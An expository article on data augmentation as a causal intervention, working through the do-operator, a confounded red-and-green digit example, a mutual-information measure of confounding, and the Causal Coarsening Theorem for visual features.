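# Data augmentation as causal intervention: which arrows of the generative graph each method removes

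## Causal graphs, the do-operator and data augmentation

Data augmentation in machine learning adds altered or synthetic examples to a training set. In the usual case, someone training an image classifier takes a few thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs, rotates each one by a random angle, keeps its label, and trains the model on the originals and the rotated copies together. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, write the assumption behind this as an equation. Let f be the true rule that gives an image x its label, and let gx be the image after a transformation g, such as a rotation. The augmentation is valid if f(gx) = f(x) for every image and every transformation in the chosen set. A practitioner can know that f has this property without knowing f itself.

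Data augmentation is traditionally used to reduce overfitting, because a model that trains on more varied examples has less opportunity to memorise them. More recently, researchers have also explained augmentation using a causal graph, a diagram of how the data came about, in which properties such as shape and colour produce the image. They treat an augmentation as an intervention that deletes some of the graph's arrows. The deleted arrows determine which misleading patterns in the training data the method can remove. This explanation relies on a few ideas from causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, most of them in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them.

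### Common augmentations

- Rotation turns the image by some angle. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) groups it with shifting, scaling and shearing as an affine transformation.
- A hue change shifts the colours, often along with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation ("colour jitter").
- Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square of the image.
- Mixup takes a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel, and the same weighted average of their labels.
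- CutMix cuts a patch out of one image, pastes it into another, and mixes the two labels in proportion to area.
- AugMix runs one image through several random chains of simple operations and blends the results with the original.
- Generated images come from a generative model, such as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step.

Practitioners often combine these methods. Mixing has a known weakness, which *Context-guided Responsible Data Augmentation with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an ambiguous training signal. The right label for a picture that is 60% cat and 40% dog, for example, is unclear.

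### Structural causal models

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, introduces a structural causal model as a computer program that produces data out of random noise. Each line of the program computes one variable:

V_i := f_i(P_i, N_i)

P_i stands for the parents of V_i, its direct causes, and N_i is a noise term, independent of all the other noise terms. The sign ":=" is an assignment, as in programming, so the right side produces the left side and the line cannot be reversed. The causal graph has one node per variable and one arrow from each parent to its child. The graphs in this literature almost always have no loops, so the assignments can run in order, parents before children.

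The textbook's first example is a made-up population in which half the people exercise regularly. Those who exercise are never overweight and never get heart disease. Those who don't exercise have a one-in-three chance of each, independently. The graph therefore has arrows from exercise to overweight and from exercise to heart disease, but none between overweight and heart disease. The rate of heart disease is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 in the whole population and 1/3 among overweight people, because everyone who is overweight is a non-exerciser. Weight predicts heart disease but has no effect on it. If one changes the program that generates the population so that everybody is overweight, and runs it again, the rate of heart disease is still 1/6.

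Exercise is a confounder in this population because it is a common cause of being overweight and of heart disease, which makes them correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation arises through the back-door path overweight ← exercise → heart disease. A back-door path is a route between two variables that begins with an arrow *into* the first of them.

A route on which two arrows meet head to head, as in A → C ← B, carries no correlation between A and B unless someone selects the data by C. The textbook illustrates this with two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients the two diseases become negatively correlated, because a patient without the first probably has the second. In the graphs below, the image takes the place of C, since the arrows from shape and colour meet there.

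### Red and green digits

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, apply this machinery to pictures. In their graph a set of confounders U produces the generative factors Z0, Z1, ..., Zn, and the factors together produce the image, X := g(Z0, ..., Zn). The label Y depends on the causal factor Z0 alone. The remaining factors are non-causal: they show in the image and do not determine the label. (The variables U do double duty in this model, since they are both the noise and the confounders; the factors have no separate noise of their own.)

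In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 images of handwritten digits in red or green ink, one person wrote 500 1s, 95% of them in red, and another wrote 500 7s, 95% of them in green. The dataset therefore has 475 red 1s, 25 green 1s, 25 red 7s and 475 green 7s. Shape is Z0, colour is Z1, and the writer is the confounder U. Neither shape nor colour causes the other, but the writer influences both, so 950 of the 1,000 images are red 1s or green 7s. The back-door path from shape to the image X is Z0 ← U → Z1 → X.

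A classifier that ignores shape and answers "1" for red and "7" for green gets the 475 red 1s and the 475 green 7s right, which is 95% of the training set. On 1,000 new digits with random colours, 250 of each digit-colour combination, it is right only on the 250 red 1s and the 250 green 7s, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that used shape would lose no accuracy. But the two rules give different answers on only 50 of the 1,000 training images. The other 950 fit both rules equally well, and colour is much easier to pick up from pixels than shape.

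Trained networks tend to end up somewhere between the two rules. Reddy and colleagues built three harder versions of the problem from MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. They used all ten digits, with colours or textures that matched the label 95% of the time in training but were unrelated to it in the test images. Digits 0 to 4 were also always thin in training, and 5 to 9 always thick. With ordinary training and no augmentation, a small network scored about 70% when only the digit's colour had matched the label in training, 50% when the background colour had matched too, and 42% when textures replaced colours. Guessing would give 10%, so the networks had learned something about shape, but small networks score above 99% on plain MNIST.

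The same defect occurs in photographs without anyone planting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the example of birds in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The birds tend to appear among trees and boughs, and classifiers trained on the collection do worse when the same object appears against a different background. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance "a feature, not a bug", and they are right as far as the training objective goes, because a model trained to predict labels as well as possible should use the background wherever it helps. To stop the model from relying on the background, someone has to remove the correlation from the data or prevent the model from using it.

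### The do-operator

The do-operator is Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. The operation do(Z1 = red) replaces the line of the program that computes colour with Z1 := red and leaves every other line unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into Z1. The only one here is U → Z1, and removing it breaks the back-door path. The arrow Z1 → X stays, because red ink still makes a red image. The idea of deleting an equation is older than the notation; *External Validity* (2015) traces it to the economists Haavelmo in 1943 and Strotz and Wold in 1960.

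Textbooks usually treat deleting arrows and replacing an equation by a constant as the same thing. In the chain A → B → C with B := A + noise and C := 2B, do(B = 7) makes C equal 14 whatever A is. The only dependence left in the equations is B → C, which is also the only arrow left after deleting the one into B. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this agreement holds for every set of equations and every such intervention, provided that the graph has an arrow only where an equation uses the variable. An arrow that no equation uses can remain after the surgery even though it represents no dependence. The remaining arrows don't depend on the value chosen, so do(Z1 = red) and do(Z1 = green) leave the same graph, and papers often write just do(Z1).

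The effect on probabilities follows from the graph. Before any intervention, the joint distribution of the digit data is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on its parents:

p(u, z0, z1, x) = p(u) p(z0 | u) p(z1 | u) p(x | z0, z1)

Under do(Z1 = red) the factor for colour drops out and the value red goes into the rest:

p(u, z0, x | do(Z1 = red)) = p(u) p(z0 | u) p(x | z0, red)

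Every combination with green ink gets probability zero. The general rule, which Kaddour and colleagues call truncated factorisation, is to delete the factors of the variables one has set and keep the others unchanged. The result is the interventional distribution.

Setting a variable to a value differs from selecting the examples that already have that value. Of the 500 red images in the dataset, 475 are 1s, so p(1 | red) = 0.95. If both writers had been given only red pens, they would have written as many 1s and 7s as before, so p(1 | do(red)) = 0.5. The textbook defines confounding as a difference between these two kinds of probability. The table below gives the numbers for the 1,000 digits, with expected counts in the last column.

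| | As collected | Keep only the red images | do(Z1 = red) | Colour by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1s | 475 | 475 | 500 | 250 |
| Green 1s | 25 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Red 7s | 25 | 25 | 500 | 250 |
| Green 7s | 475 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

In the last column, a coin toss decides the pen for each digit. Randomised trials also assign treatments by chance, because a variable that only chance affects has no incoming arrows, and so every back-door path that began with one is closed. A classifier trained on those 1,000 images would gain nothing from colour.

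All of this assumes that the other lines of the program stay the same. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a vaccine removes a virus from a population, the virus adapts, and a mechanism that nobody intervened on changes. The assumption is about the world, and it seems safe enough for pens and digits, but the data as collected can't confirm it.

### Hard and soft interventions, and counterfactuals

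A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one keeps the causes but changes how the variable responds to them. If the first writer sometimes mislaid the red pen, so that shape and colour matched 70% of the time instead of 95%, that would be a soft intervention on colour, because the arrow from writer to colour would remain but be weaker.

Papers define "hard" and "soft" interventions differently, and they disagree about how to classify the coin toss. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) counts an intervention as hard if it forces either a new value or a new distribution on the variable. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) likewise allows the variable to remain random, with the do-operator's constant as a special case. Beretta reserves "hard" for constants, and *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient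 Neural Events* (2022) calls an independent random draw "soft". For augmentation, the arrows matter most, and by that test the coin toss is hard because the colour no longer depends on the writer's habit.

Interventions describe populations, while a counterfactual describes one example that already exists, such as how a particular image would have looked if its colour had been different and all its noise terms the same. Beretta illustrates the difference with a drug that, if everyone takes it, leaves 90% of patients in good health but harms the other 10%, who would have been well without it. Giving the drug to everyone is the right policy, even though some patients would have been better off untreated.

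Kaddour and colleagues compare two ways to generate an image of an object on a new background. Sampling from the interventional distribution may give a very diverse set of images, all with that kind of object and that background. Sampling from the counterfactual distribution should give the original image with only the background changed. For the digits, do(Z1 = green) generates new green 1s and 7s, while the counterfactual of one red 7 is the same 7 in green, with its slant and wobbly crossbar unchanged. Computing the counterfactual requires inferring the noise behind the image, intervening, and regenerating the image.

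### Where the label goes

So far, the causal factor has been a direct cause of the label (Z0 → Y), as in Reddy and colleagues' graph. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) uses the same arrow. For example, when a photographer takes and labels a picture of a scene, the camera produces the image from everything in the scene, and the photographer bases the label on the relevant part, such as the object's shape. The image and label are then two effects of a shared cause, with no arrow between them.

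Other papers treat the label as a cause of what appears in the image. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) draws an arrow from label to pixels on the grounds that a real cow or camel caused the pattern of light in the photograph. With digits, the writer decides on a seven before moving the pen, so the graph runs Y → Z0 → X. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this the dominant view of digit recognition. As some evidence for it, the paper notes that extra unlabelled images usually improve a classifier, and that many such experiments favour the reading in which the label causes the image.

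The same paper also presents the opposite view, X → Y, in which the image causes the label. Annotators assigned most labels in most datasets after looking at the finished image. Akbar and colleagues use a model of this kind, in which the label is a function of the image, plus noise and the effect of a hidden confounder.

These views can be compatible, because they may concern different variables. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) puts two labels in one graph. The true class is unobserved and causes the features of the image. The recorded class is assigned by an annotator from those features, possibly with mistakes. The paper's independence results hold for either label, but some other arguments about augmentation depend on which label the graph uses.

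## Four places to intervene and the arrows each removes

Reddy and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the graph for the red and green digits, sort augmentation methods by what each one intervenes on: the finished image X, the causal factor Z0, the non-causal factors that share a confounder with Z0, or Z0 together with those factors. All four close the back-door paths from shape to image, but only the three that act on factors also make shape and colour independent. The proofs apply to data drawn entirely from the altered graph. Training sets usually mix such data with the original data, so some of the correlation between shape and colour tends to remain.

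### The model and its altered versions

The unaltered model has three lines:

U ~ p(U)

Z_i := f_i(parents of Z_i), for i = 0, ..., n

X := g(Z_0, ..., Z_n)

The sign "~" stands for a random draw. All the parents of the factors are in U, so no factor causes another. Reddy and colleagues write Z_cnf for the non-causal factors that share a parent with Z0. For the digits, Z_cnf contains only the colour. The angle at which someone laid the paper on the scanner would be outside Z_cnf, because it is unrelated to the digit.

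Each altered model changes some of these lines:

- do(Z0) replaces the line for the causal factor with Z0 ~ p(Z0), a fresh draw from the overall distribution of shapes. Each writer tosses a coin to decide between a 1 and a 7, and reaches for the usual pen.
- do(Z_cnf) replaces the line for each confounded non-causal factor with Z_i ~ p(Z_i). The writers choose their digits as before, and a coin toss decides the pen.
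- do(Z0, Z_cnf) makes both replacements, with a separate coin toss for digit and pen.
- do(X) keeps all three lines but calls their result X′, and then sets X := h(X′), where h is an operation such as blanking out a square.

The factor interventions use random draws because a constant would be useless for the causal factor. For example, do(Z0 = 1) produces a training set of only 1s.

On the back-door path Z0 ← U → Z_i → X, intervening on Z0 removes the first arrow, intervening on Z_cnf removes the middle one, and intervening on X removes the last. Reddy and colleagues point out that closing the path is not enough. Intervening on X also removes Z0 → X, the arrow a classifier needs to learn shape from pixels. It leaves both arrows out of U in place, so red ink is still associated with 1s.

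| Intervention | Arrows removed | Z0 → X | Z0 and Z_cnf afterwards | Methods assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X) | All factors → X | Removed | Still correlated | Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, AugMix, AutoAugment |
| do(Z0) | U → Z0 | Kept | Independent | Conditional generative models, including diffusion models |
| do(Z_cnf) | U → Z_cnf | Kept | Independent | Image translation with CycleGAN |
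| do(Z0, Z_cnf) | U → Z0 and U → Z_cnf | Kept | Independent | Counterfactual generative networks |

AutoAugment searches for a good combination of standard image operations. It and the other pixel operations may not belong under do(X), because h takes the old image as input, so X still depends on the factors.

The closest fit is *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021), which builds each image with three networks, one for the object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. Each network receives its own class label, drawn at random and independently of the other two, so the result can be an ostrich shape with strawberry texture in front of a diving scene. This is almost exactly do(Z0, Z_cnf). The only difference is that Sauer and Geiger draw all classes with equal probability, while Reddy and colleagues draw them according to their frequencies in the data.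 The two methods coincide when the classes are balanced.

CycleGAN is a looser fit. It is a pair of networks that learn to translate images from one set into images that could belong to another, such as dark-haired people into blond ones. This amounts to an intervention on Z_cnf if the attribute that changes is non-causal, but nothing in the architecture restricts it to such attributes. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained a modified CycleGAN to turn a red 9 into a red 7, which changes the causal factor. The same kind of network can appear in more than one row of the table because the intervention depends on which factor the method changes.

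Reddy and colleagues favour do(Z0) because it needs only one intervention. Suppose that the first writer also slants every digit and the second writes upright. Randomising the pens would leave slant correlated with shape, so anyone using do(Z_cnf) must also find slant and every other habit that differs between the writers. Randomising the digit removes all of these correlations at once. Colour and slant remain correlated because the arrows from the writer to both are still there, but neither predicts the digit. However, the generator has to produce a convincing new object with a new label, and in the paper's tests the results depended heavily on which generator was used.

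### Measuring confounding

Reddy and colleagues call the ordered pair (Z_i, Z_j) unconfounded if observing a value of Z_j and setting Z_j to that value by intervention give the same distribution for Z_i, that is, if p(Z_i | Z_j) = p(Z_i | do(Z_j)).

To turn this yes-or-no condition into a number, they use directed information, following Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*:

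I(Z_i → Z_j) = E[ log ( p(Z_i | Z_j) / p(Z_i | do(Z_j)) ) ]

E is the average over the pairs of values that occur in the data. The expression is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero exactly when the two agree. The variable to the right of the arrow in the notation is the one that gets set, and this arrow is not an arrow of the causal graph.

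Raginsky introduced the quantity as a measure of causality, and critics objected that it can be zero where one variable plainly affects another. A light switch and a lamp show the problem. Seeing the switch on and turning it on lead to the same prediction for the lamp, so I(lamp → switch) is zero although the switch controls the lamp. Wieczorek and Roth (2019), in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, answer that directed information measures the absence of confounding, and that the strength of an effect needs a separate measure. Reddy and colleagues use it in the way that Wieczorek and Roth recommend. Because its value depends on the direction, they add up both directions:

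CNF(Z_i; Z_j) = I(Z_i → Z_j) + I(Z_j → Z_i)

Their first result about this measure is that, in their graph, it equals twice the mutual information between the two factors. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(Z_i; Z_j) = E[ log ( p(Z_i, Z_j) / (p(Z_i) p(Z_j)) ) ]

The proof first shows that p(Z_i | do(Z_j)) = p(Z_i), meaning that setting one factor does nothing to another. Reddy and colleagues get this from the adjustment formula, which computes the effect of an intervention by averaging over the confounders:

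p(Z_i | do(Z_j)) = Σ_u p(Z_i | Z_j, u) p(u)

Z_i and Z_j are independent for a fixed value u of the shared confounders, because the only other path between them, Z_i → X ← Z_j, creates no correlation when both arrows point into the image. So Z_j drops out of the first factor, and the sum becomes Σ_u p(Z_i | u) p(u), which is p(Z_i). Raginsky's paper contains a shorter argument: an intervention can change only the variables downstream of it, and no factor here is downstream of another.

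With p(Z_i) in place of p(Z_i | do(Z_j)), each directed information becomes the average of log ( p(Z_i | Z_j) / p(Z_i) ). This is the mutual information, because p(Z_i, Z_j) = p(Z_i | Z_j) p(Z_j). It is the same in both directions, so the sum is 2 I(Z_i; Z_j). The formula no longer contains the do-operator, so anyone who has a record of the factors behind each image can compute the measure from existing data, without running an experiment.

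A digit whose colour matches (a red 1 or a green 7) contributes log2(0.95/0.5), or 0.926 bits, and a mismatched one contributes log2(0.05/0.5), or −3.322 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 = 0.714 bits. It would be 1 bit if colour predicted the digit perfectly. The confounding measure is twice 0.714, about 1.43.

Reddy and colleagues also computed the measure on their coloured MNIST digits while varying the share of digits that took a preset colour. It was 0.072 when the share was 10%, 0.249 at 20%, 1.244 at 50%, 3.585 at 90% and 4.041 at 95%. These figures are consistent with natural logarithms, for which the maximum with ten digits and ten colours is 2 ln 10, or about 4.61. Confounding rises with the correlation, but the paper's description of the two as directly proportional is too strong, because doubling the share from 10% to 20% more than triples the measure.

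### Why the factor interventions bring it to zero

The second result is that CNF(Z0; Z_i) = 0 after an intervention on Z0, on Z_i or on both. Given the first result, it is enough to show that the mutual information is zero, or equivalently that p(Z0, Z_i) = p(Z0) p(Z_i). Each of the three interventions deletes at least one arrow from any path through a shared confounder, Z0 ← U → Z_i. The only other paths between the factors run through the image and are already blocked, so the factors are independent.

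In the example, each of the three interventions gives 250 digits of each kind and 0 bits of mutual information between shape and colour, as the coin toss for colour did earlier. An intervention on X leaves the route through the writer intact, so the mutual information stays at 0.714 bits.

Zero mutual information is a property of the data, and a classifier trained on such data may still use colour. Reddy and colleagues use a common definition of invariance, which requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of Z_i given Z0, and they list zero confounding among the conditions for it. But a classifier that uses only shape satisfies this definition even on the original 95% data, and one that predicts "1" for red ink violates it even on balanced data. Removing the confounding only stops the colour rule from improving accuracy on the training data.

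### Adding the new data to the old

So far the data have come only from an altered model, but in practice people add the new images to the original ones. Sauer and Geiger train on both, in equal amounts for ImageNet. Reddy and colleagues define the augmented dataset as the union of old and new data, and write that with appropriate new data, the union looks as though it came from a graph without the back-door path. Their propositions don't establish this for the union, and simple arithmetic shows that whether it holds depends on what one adds.

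| Training set | Red 1s | Green 1s | Red 7s | Green 7s | Match | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 0.714 bits |
| Interventional | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Original + interventional | 725 | 275 | 275 | 725 | 72.5% | 0.151 bits |
| New data with a 5% match | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 0.714 bits |
| Original + new data with a 5% match | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 bits |

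Pooling equal amounts of original and interventional data removes about four fifths of the mutual information. With k interventional images for every original one, the share of matching images is 50% + 45%/(1 + k), which approaches 50% as k grows but never reaches it. Adding 9,000 interventional images to 1,000 original ones would still leave 54.5% of the images matching and about 0.006 bits of mutual information.

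The pool is the result of a soft intervention. If the new images come from do(Z_cnf), the writer's habit determines half the pens in the pool and a coin toss determines the other half.

A weaker correlation may be enough in practice. The rules "go by shape" and "go by colour" disagree on 50 of the original 1,000 images and on 550 of the 2,000 in the pool, so a classifier that relies on colour now makes many more errors in training. This fits Sauer and Geiger's results on digits, where adding more generated images always improved test performance. On ImageNet, however, using more generated than real images only lengthened training.

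Published experiments add too few images to remove much of the correlation. Reddy and colleagues tried adding between 1,000 and 50,000 images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so adding 50,000 in which colour is independent of the digit would lower the share in their preset colour from 95% to about 56%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

To reach zero, the new data have to be correlated in the opposite direction, as in the last two rows of the table. One way to get a 5% match is to add a copy of every original image in the other colour, so the 475 red 1s yield 475 green 1s. This is still an intervention on colour, but the new colour depends on the old one, so the copies taken alone are as strongly correlated as the originals. With ten colours, one recoloured copy per image isn't enough, because about 48% of the pool would still match. Adding a copy in each of the nine other colours would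 balance the set exactly.

Reddy and colleagues (2022) targeted the rare combinations in this way. Their network learned to change the digit while keeping the colour, and they used it to produce pairings that the original data lacked. Adding these images to the original data weakens the correlation, though they write that it breaks it. For the coloured digits they added 10,000 images, and even if every one was a mismatch, about 81% of the resulting 70,000 would still have matched.

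In the perfectly balanced pool, colour alone no longer predicts the digit, but colour together with the image's origin does. Red still means 1 among the original images and means 7 among the generated ones, each with 95% reliability. If the generated images have recognisable flaws, a classifier could learn this combined rule and score 95% without using shape. The confounding measure would miss it, because it compares Z0 with one other factor at a time. Whether networks learn such a rule in practice is a separate question, but Sauer and Geiger report that their generated images are less realistic than ordinary ones. They suspect that this gap is part of the reason their classifier still relied somewhat on backgrounds.

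### Balancing a dataset without intervening

Copying existing images can also reach 0 bits, without generating new ones. If each of the 50 mismatched digits appears 19 times in the training set, there are 475 images of each kind, and colour no longer predicts the digit. Reddy and colleagues used a similar method as one of their baselines, copying the images that lack the spurious correlation until there were as many copies as images in the original dataset.

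The table of counts looks the same as after an intervention, but the dataset can differ in ways the table doesn't show. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) makes the general point that balancing data is not equivalent to dropping an edge of the causal graph, and the balanced distribution may not factorise according to the intended graph.

A variant of the example shows how this happens. Suppose both writers now write both digits. The first writes 1s 90% of the time and independently picks the red pen 90% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Of 1,000 digits, 410 are red 1s, 410 are green 7s, 90 are green 1s, and 90 are red 7s. Randomly keeping 90 of each kind makes shape and colour independent. But the first writer wrote nearly all the remaining red 1s, the second wrote nearly all the remaining green 7s, and the other two groups are evenly split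 between them. As a result, the first writer produced 74% of the remaining 1s and 74% of the remaining red images.

Both arrows out of the writer remain. The selection has produced a dependence that happens to cancel the correlation between shape and colour, but a classifier can still use the writer's slant to guess the digit. After do(Z0), each writer would produce half of the 1s, and slant would not help predict the digit. After do(Z_cnf) with colour as the only factor in the set, each writer would produce half of the red images, but slant would still predict the digit.

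*Mind the Graph* concludes that balancing should not be a default step, and that the remedy should be chosen based on the application's causal graph. This seems right when people plan to apply a second remedy after balancing, because a method designed for a graph without some arrow may fail on data that only look as if that arrow were missing.

Balancing also reuses the same 50 mismatched digits, so a classifier may memorise them. A good generator can produce new ones, but it also needs training data. Reddy and colleagues trained their conditional generative models on the uncorrelated part of the training set, the same images that balancing copies.

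### What the framework assumes

Both results about the measure assume that there are no arrows between factors. Suppose instead that shape causes colour, with no confounder, because the digits come from a workbook that prints 1s in red and 7s in green, with 5% misprints. I(shape → colour) is still 0.714 bits, because setting the colour does not change the shape. I(colour → shape) is zero, because seeing a shape and setting it lead to the same prediction for colour. The sum is 0.714 bits, so the measure indicates confounding even though there is none.

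A follow-up by two members of the group corrects this. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, replace the sum with the smaller of the two values, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

CNF-1(Z_i, Z_j) = 1 − exp(−min( I(Z_i → Z_j), I(Z_j → Z_i) ))

This gives zero for the workbook and about 0.39 for the two writers. But one dataset is no longer enough, because computing the interventional probabilities takes data from several settings, including some where someone has intervened on one variable but not on those it affects. In simulations on random graphs with 10 to 25 variables, the measure detected at least 95% of the confounded pairs, but between 17% and 36% of the pairs it flagged were not confounded.

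Arrows between factors also affect what an intervention can remove. In the workbook, do(Z0) would leave shape and colour correlated, because the colour follows whatever shape the coin toss picks. Only an intervention on colour would separate them. If the arrow instead runs from a non-causal factor to the causal one, only an intervention on the causal factor separates them. This may be the case in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which Reddy and colleagues tested hair-colour classifiers. They chose a training set of 60,000 non-blond and 20,000 blond men, and 10,000 non-blond and 20,000 blond women, which gives 0.105 bits of mutual information between gender and hair colour. Some of that correlation plausibly arises because women dye their hair blond more often, which would be an arrow from gender to hair colour. Intervening on hair colour would still remove the correlation,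 but changing the gender and letting hair colour follow would not.

Another assumption is that g is invertible, meaning that the image determines all the factors that produced it. Changing one factor of an existing image requires this, because the others must first be inferred from the image. Sampling new images from an altered model does not. The assumption fails, for example, when a green digit is on a background of the same green, because the resulting plain green square doesn't reveal the digit's shape.

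Finally, one has to know the factors. Computing the mutual information requires a record of each factor for each image, and do(Z_cnf) requires a complete list of the confounded factors. Sauer and Geiger assume that the causal structure is known, and acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than is usual in methods that try to discover the factors. Intervening on Z0 alone requires no such list, but it needs a generator that changes the shape and leaves every other factor unchanged, including those nobody has thought of.

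## Why changing an image differs from changing what produced it

Someone who wants a green 7 can hand the writer a green pen or recolour a scan of a red 7. Handing over the pen is an intervention on the factor, do(Z1 = green). Recolouring changes only the image, since the writer still used a red pen. Most augmentation edits images in this way, because the people who train classifiers have the images and usually can't go back to the scene. An edited image can stand in for one from an altered scene only under certain conditions.

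In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) worked out the difference between changing an image and changing what produced it. They considered a target behaviour T, such as whether a neuron fires after an animal sees an image, or whether a person says that the image shows a 7. The image I affects T, and some of the hidden causes behind the image (H1, H2 and so on) may also affect T directly.

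### Horizontal and vertical bars

The main example uses small black-and-white images. A horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels, and a vertical bar is a complete column. Two fair coin flips determine whether the hidden causes H1 and H2 are on. If H1 is on, the image contains a vertical bar, and if H2 is on, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour T depends on whether there is a horizontal bar and on H1 itself, but not on the vertical bar. For example, H1 could be a nearby tree, which looks like a vertical bar and whose rustling also excites the neuron whose behaviour is T.

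Chalupka and colleagues list a probability for each of the four cases. Up to rounding, they fit a simple sum, in which each term on the right counts only if its condition holds:

P(T = 1) = 1/3 (if H1 is on) + 2/3 (if the image has a horizontal bar)

Among images without a horizontal bar, those with a vertical bar must have H1 on, so T occurs in a third of them. In those with no vertical bar, H1 is off and T never occurs. The vertical bar therefore helps predict T in these images.

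Suppose an experimenter replaces the image the world produced with one that has only a vertical bar. H1 is still on half the time, so T occurs with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Replacing the image with one that has no bars also gives 1/6. Switching H1 on in the world, with H2 off, gives 1/3, the same as seeing the vertical bar.

| Image | T = 1 when the world produced the image | T = 1 when an experimenter put it there |
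|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Chalupka and colleagues call the experimenter's operation a visual manipulation and write it man(I = i). It changes the pixels to those of image i and leaves the hidden causes alone. The two columns of the table come from two formulas, where h runs over the states of the hidden causes:

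P(T | I = i) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) P(h)

They differ only in the last factor, because an image that an experimenter put there is no evidence about the hidden causes.

The 1/6 is an average over worlds with H1 on and off. Painting a vertical bar into any single image doesn't change whether T occurs. For example, an image with no bars came from a world with H1 off, where T never occurs, so T still won't occur after someone adds the bar.

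The paper describes the vertical bar as being as strongly correlated with T as the horizontal one, but this doesn't match its own numbers. T occurs for 2/3 of the images with a vertical bar and 1/3 of those without, compared with 5/6 and 1/6 for the horizontal bar. The example works anyway, since a clue can be weaker than the real cause and still mislead. (If the two bars did matter equally, the paper's main theorem would fail for this example, as shown below.)

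### Pixels constitute features

The operation man(I = i) works on the image just as the do-operator works on any other variable. Chalupka and colleagues introduce a new symbol because of features of the image, such as "contains a horizontal bar". The do-operator presupposes variables that someone can set separately, such as smoking and lung cancer. A horizontal bar can't be set separately from its row of black pixels, because the bar is that row of pixels. In the paper's terms, pixels constitute a feature and do not cause it, just as atoms constitute a table. Nobody can remove the bar and keep every pixel as it was, so there is no arrow from pixels to bar for an intervention to cut.

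They therefore apply do only to macro-variables, which are features computed from the pixels, and define it in terms of man. The visual cause C (here, whether the image has a horizontal bar) is the feature that determines the image's effect on T. The spurious correlate S (here, whether the image has a vertical bar) captures the other differences between images that help to predict T. An intervention do(C = c′) is a manipulation that replaces the image with one in which C equals c′ and S is unchanged.

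Keeping S fixed takes care, because features can share pixels. If a horizontal and a vertical bar cross, turning any pixel in the row white removes the horizontal bar. Turning the shared pixel white removes the vertical bar too, so the change has to be made elsewhere in the row. Sometimes no suitable image exists. If C is the image's average brightness and S is the presence of some shape, raising the brightness to its maximum erases the shape. Chalupka and colleagues don't regard this as a special weakness, because physical constraints limit interventions outside images even more.

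Fixing S doesn't always separate causes from clues, either. If a single coin controlled both H1 and H2, every image would have both bars or neither. T would then occur whenever a horizontal bar arose naturally, but only 5/6 of the time when an experimenter added one, because the horizontal bar would be both a cause of T and a sign of H1. The paper's appendix has a similar case, in which the image is either all black or all white.

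Even do(C = c′) edits the picture and leaves H2 unchanged. After the one-pixel edit, the image has a row that is black except for a single gap. If H2 had been off from the start, the image would have been a random one without horizontal bars, and such images rarely contain a nearly complete row. The two changes have the same effect on T but produce different pictures. Reddy and colleagues use do(Z1) to mean an intervention on the hidden cause, so the do symbol stands for different operations in the two papers.

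Chalupka and colleagues also trained a network to find the smallest edit that changes the visual cause, and suggested augmenting the training data with the edited images. On the bar images, almost 40% of the first network's edits failed to change the cause as intended. They then had the network propose edits, checked the real effect of each one, and retrained on the results. After twenty rounds, about 6% of the edits failed, and the network had learned not to change the vertical bar.

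### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Since seeing an image and putting it there can give different probabilities, one might expect observational data to be useless for finding the visual cause. The Causal Coarsening Theorem is a partial answer to this worry. It compares two ways of sorting all possible images into classes:

- The observational partition puts two images together if they predict T equally well, meaning that P(T | I = i) is the same for both.
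- The causal partition puts them together if they have the same effect on T, meaning that P(T | man(I = i)) is the same for both.

The bar images fall into four observational classes, with probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and two causal classes, with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. Each causal class consists of two whole observational classes. According to the theorem, the causal partition is almost always such a coarsening of the observational one, so it may merge observational classes but doesn't split them.

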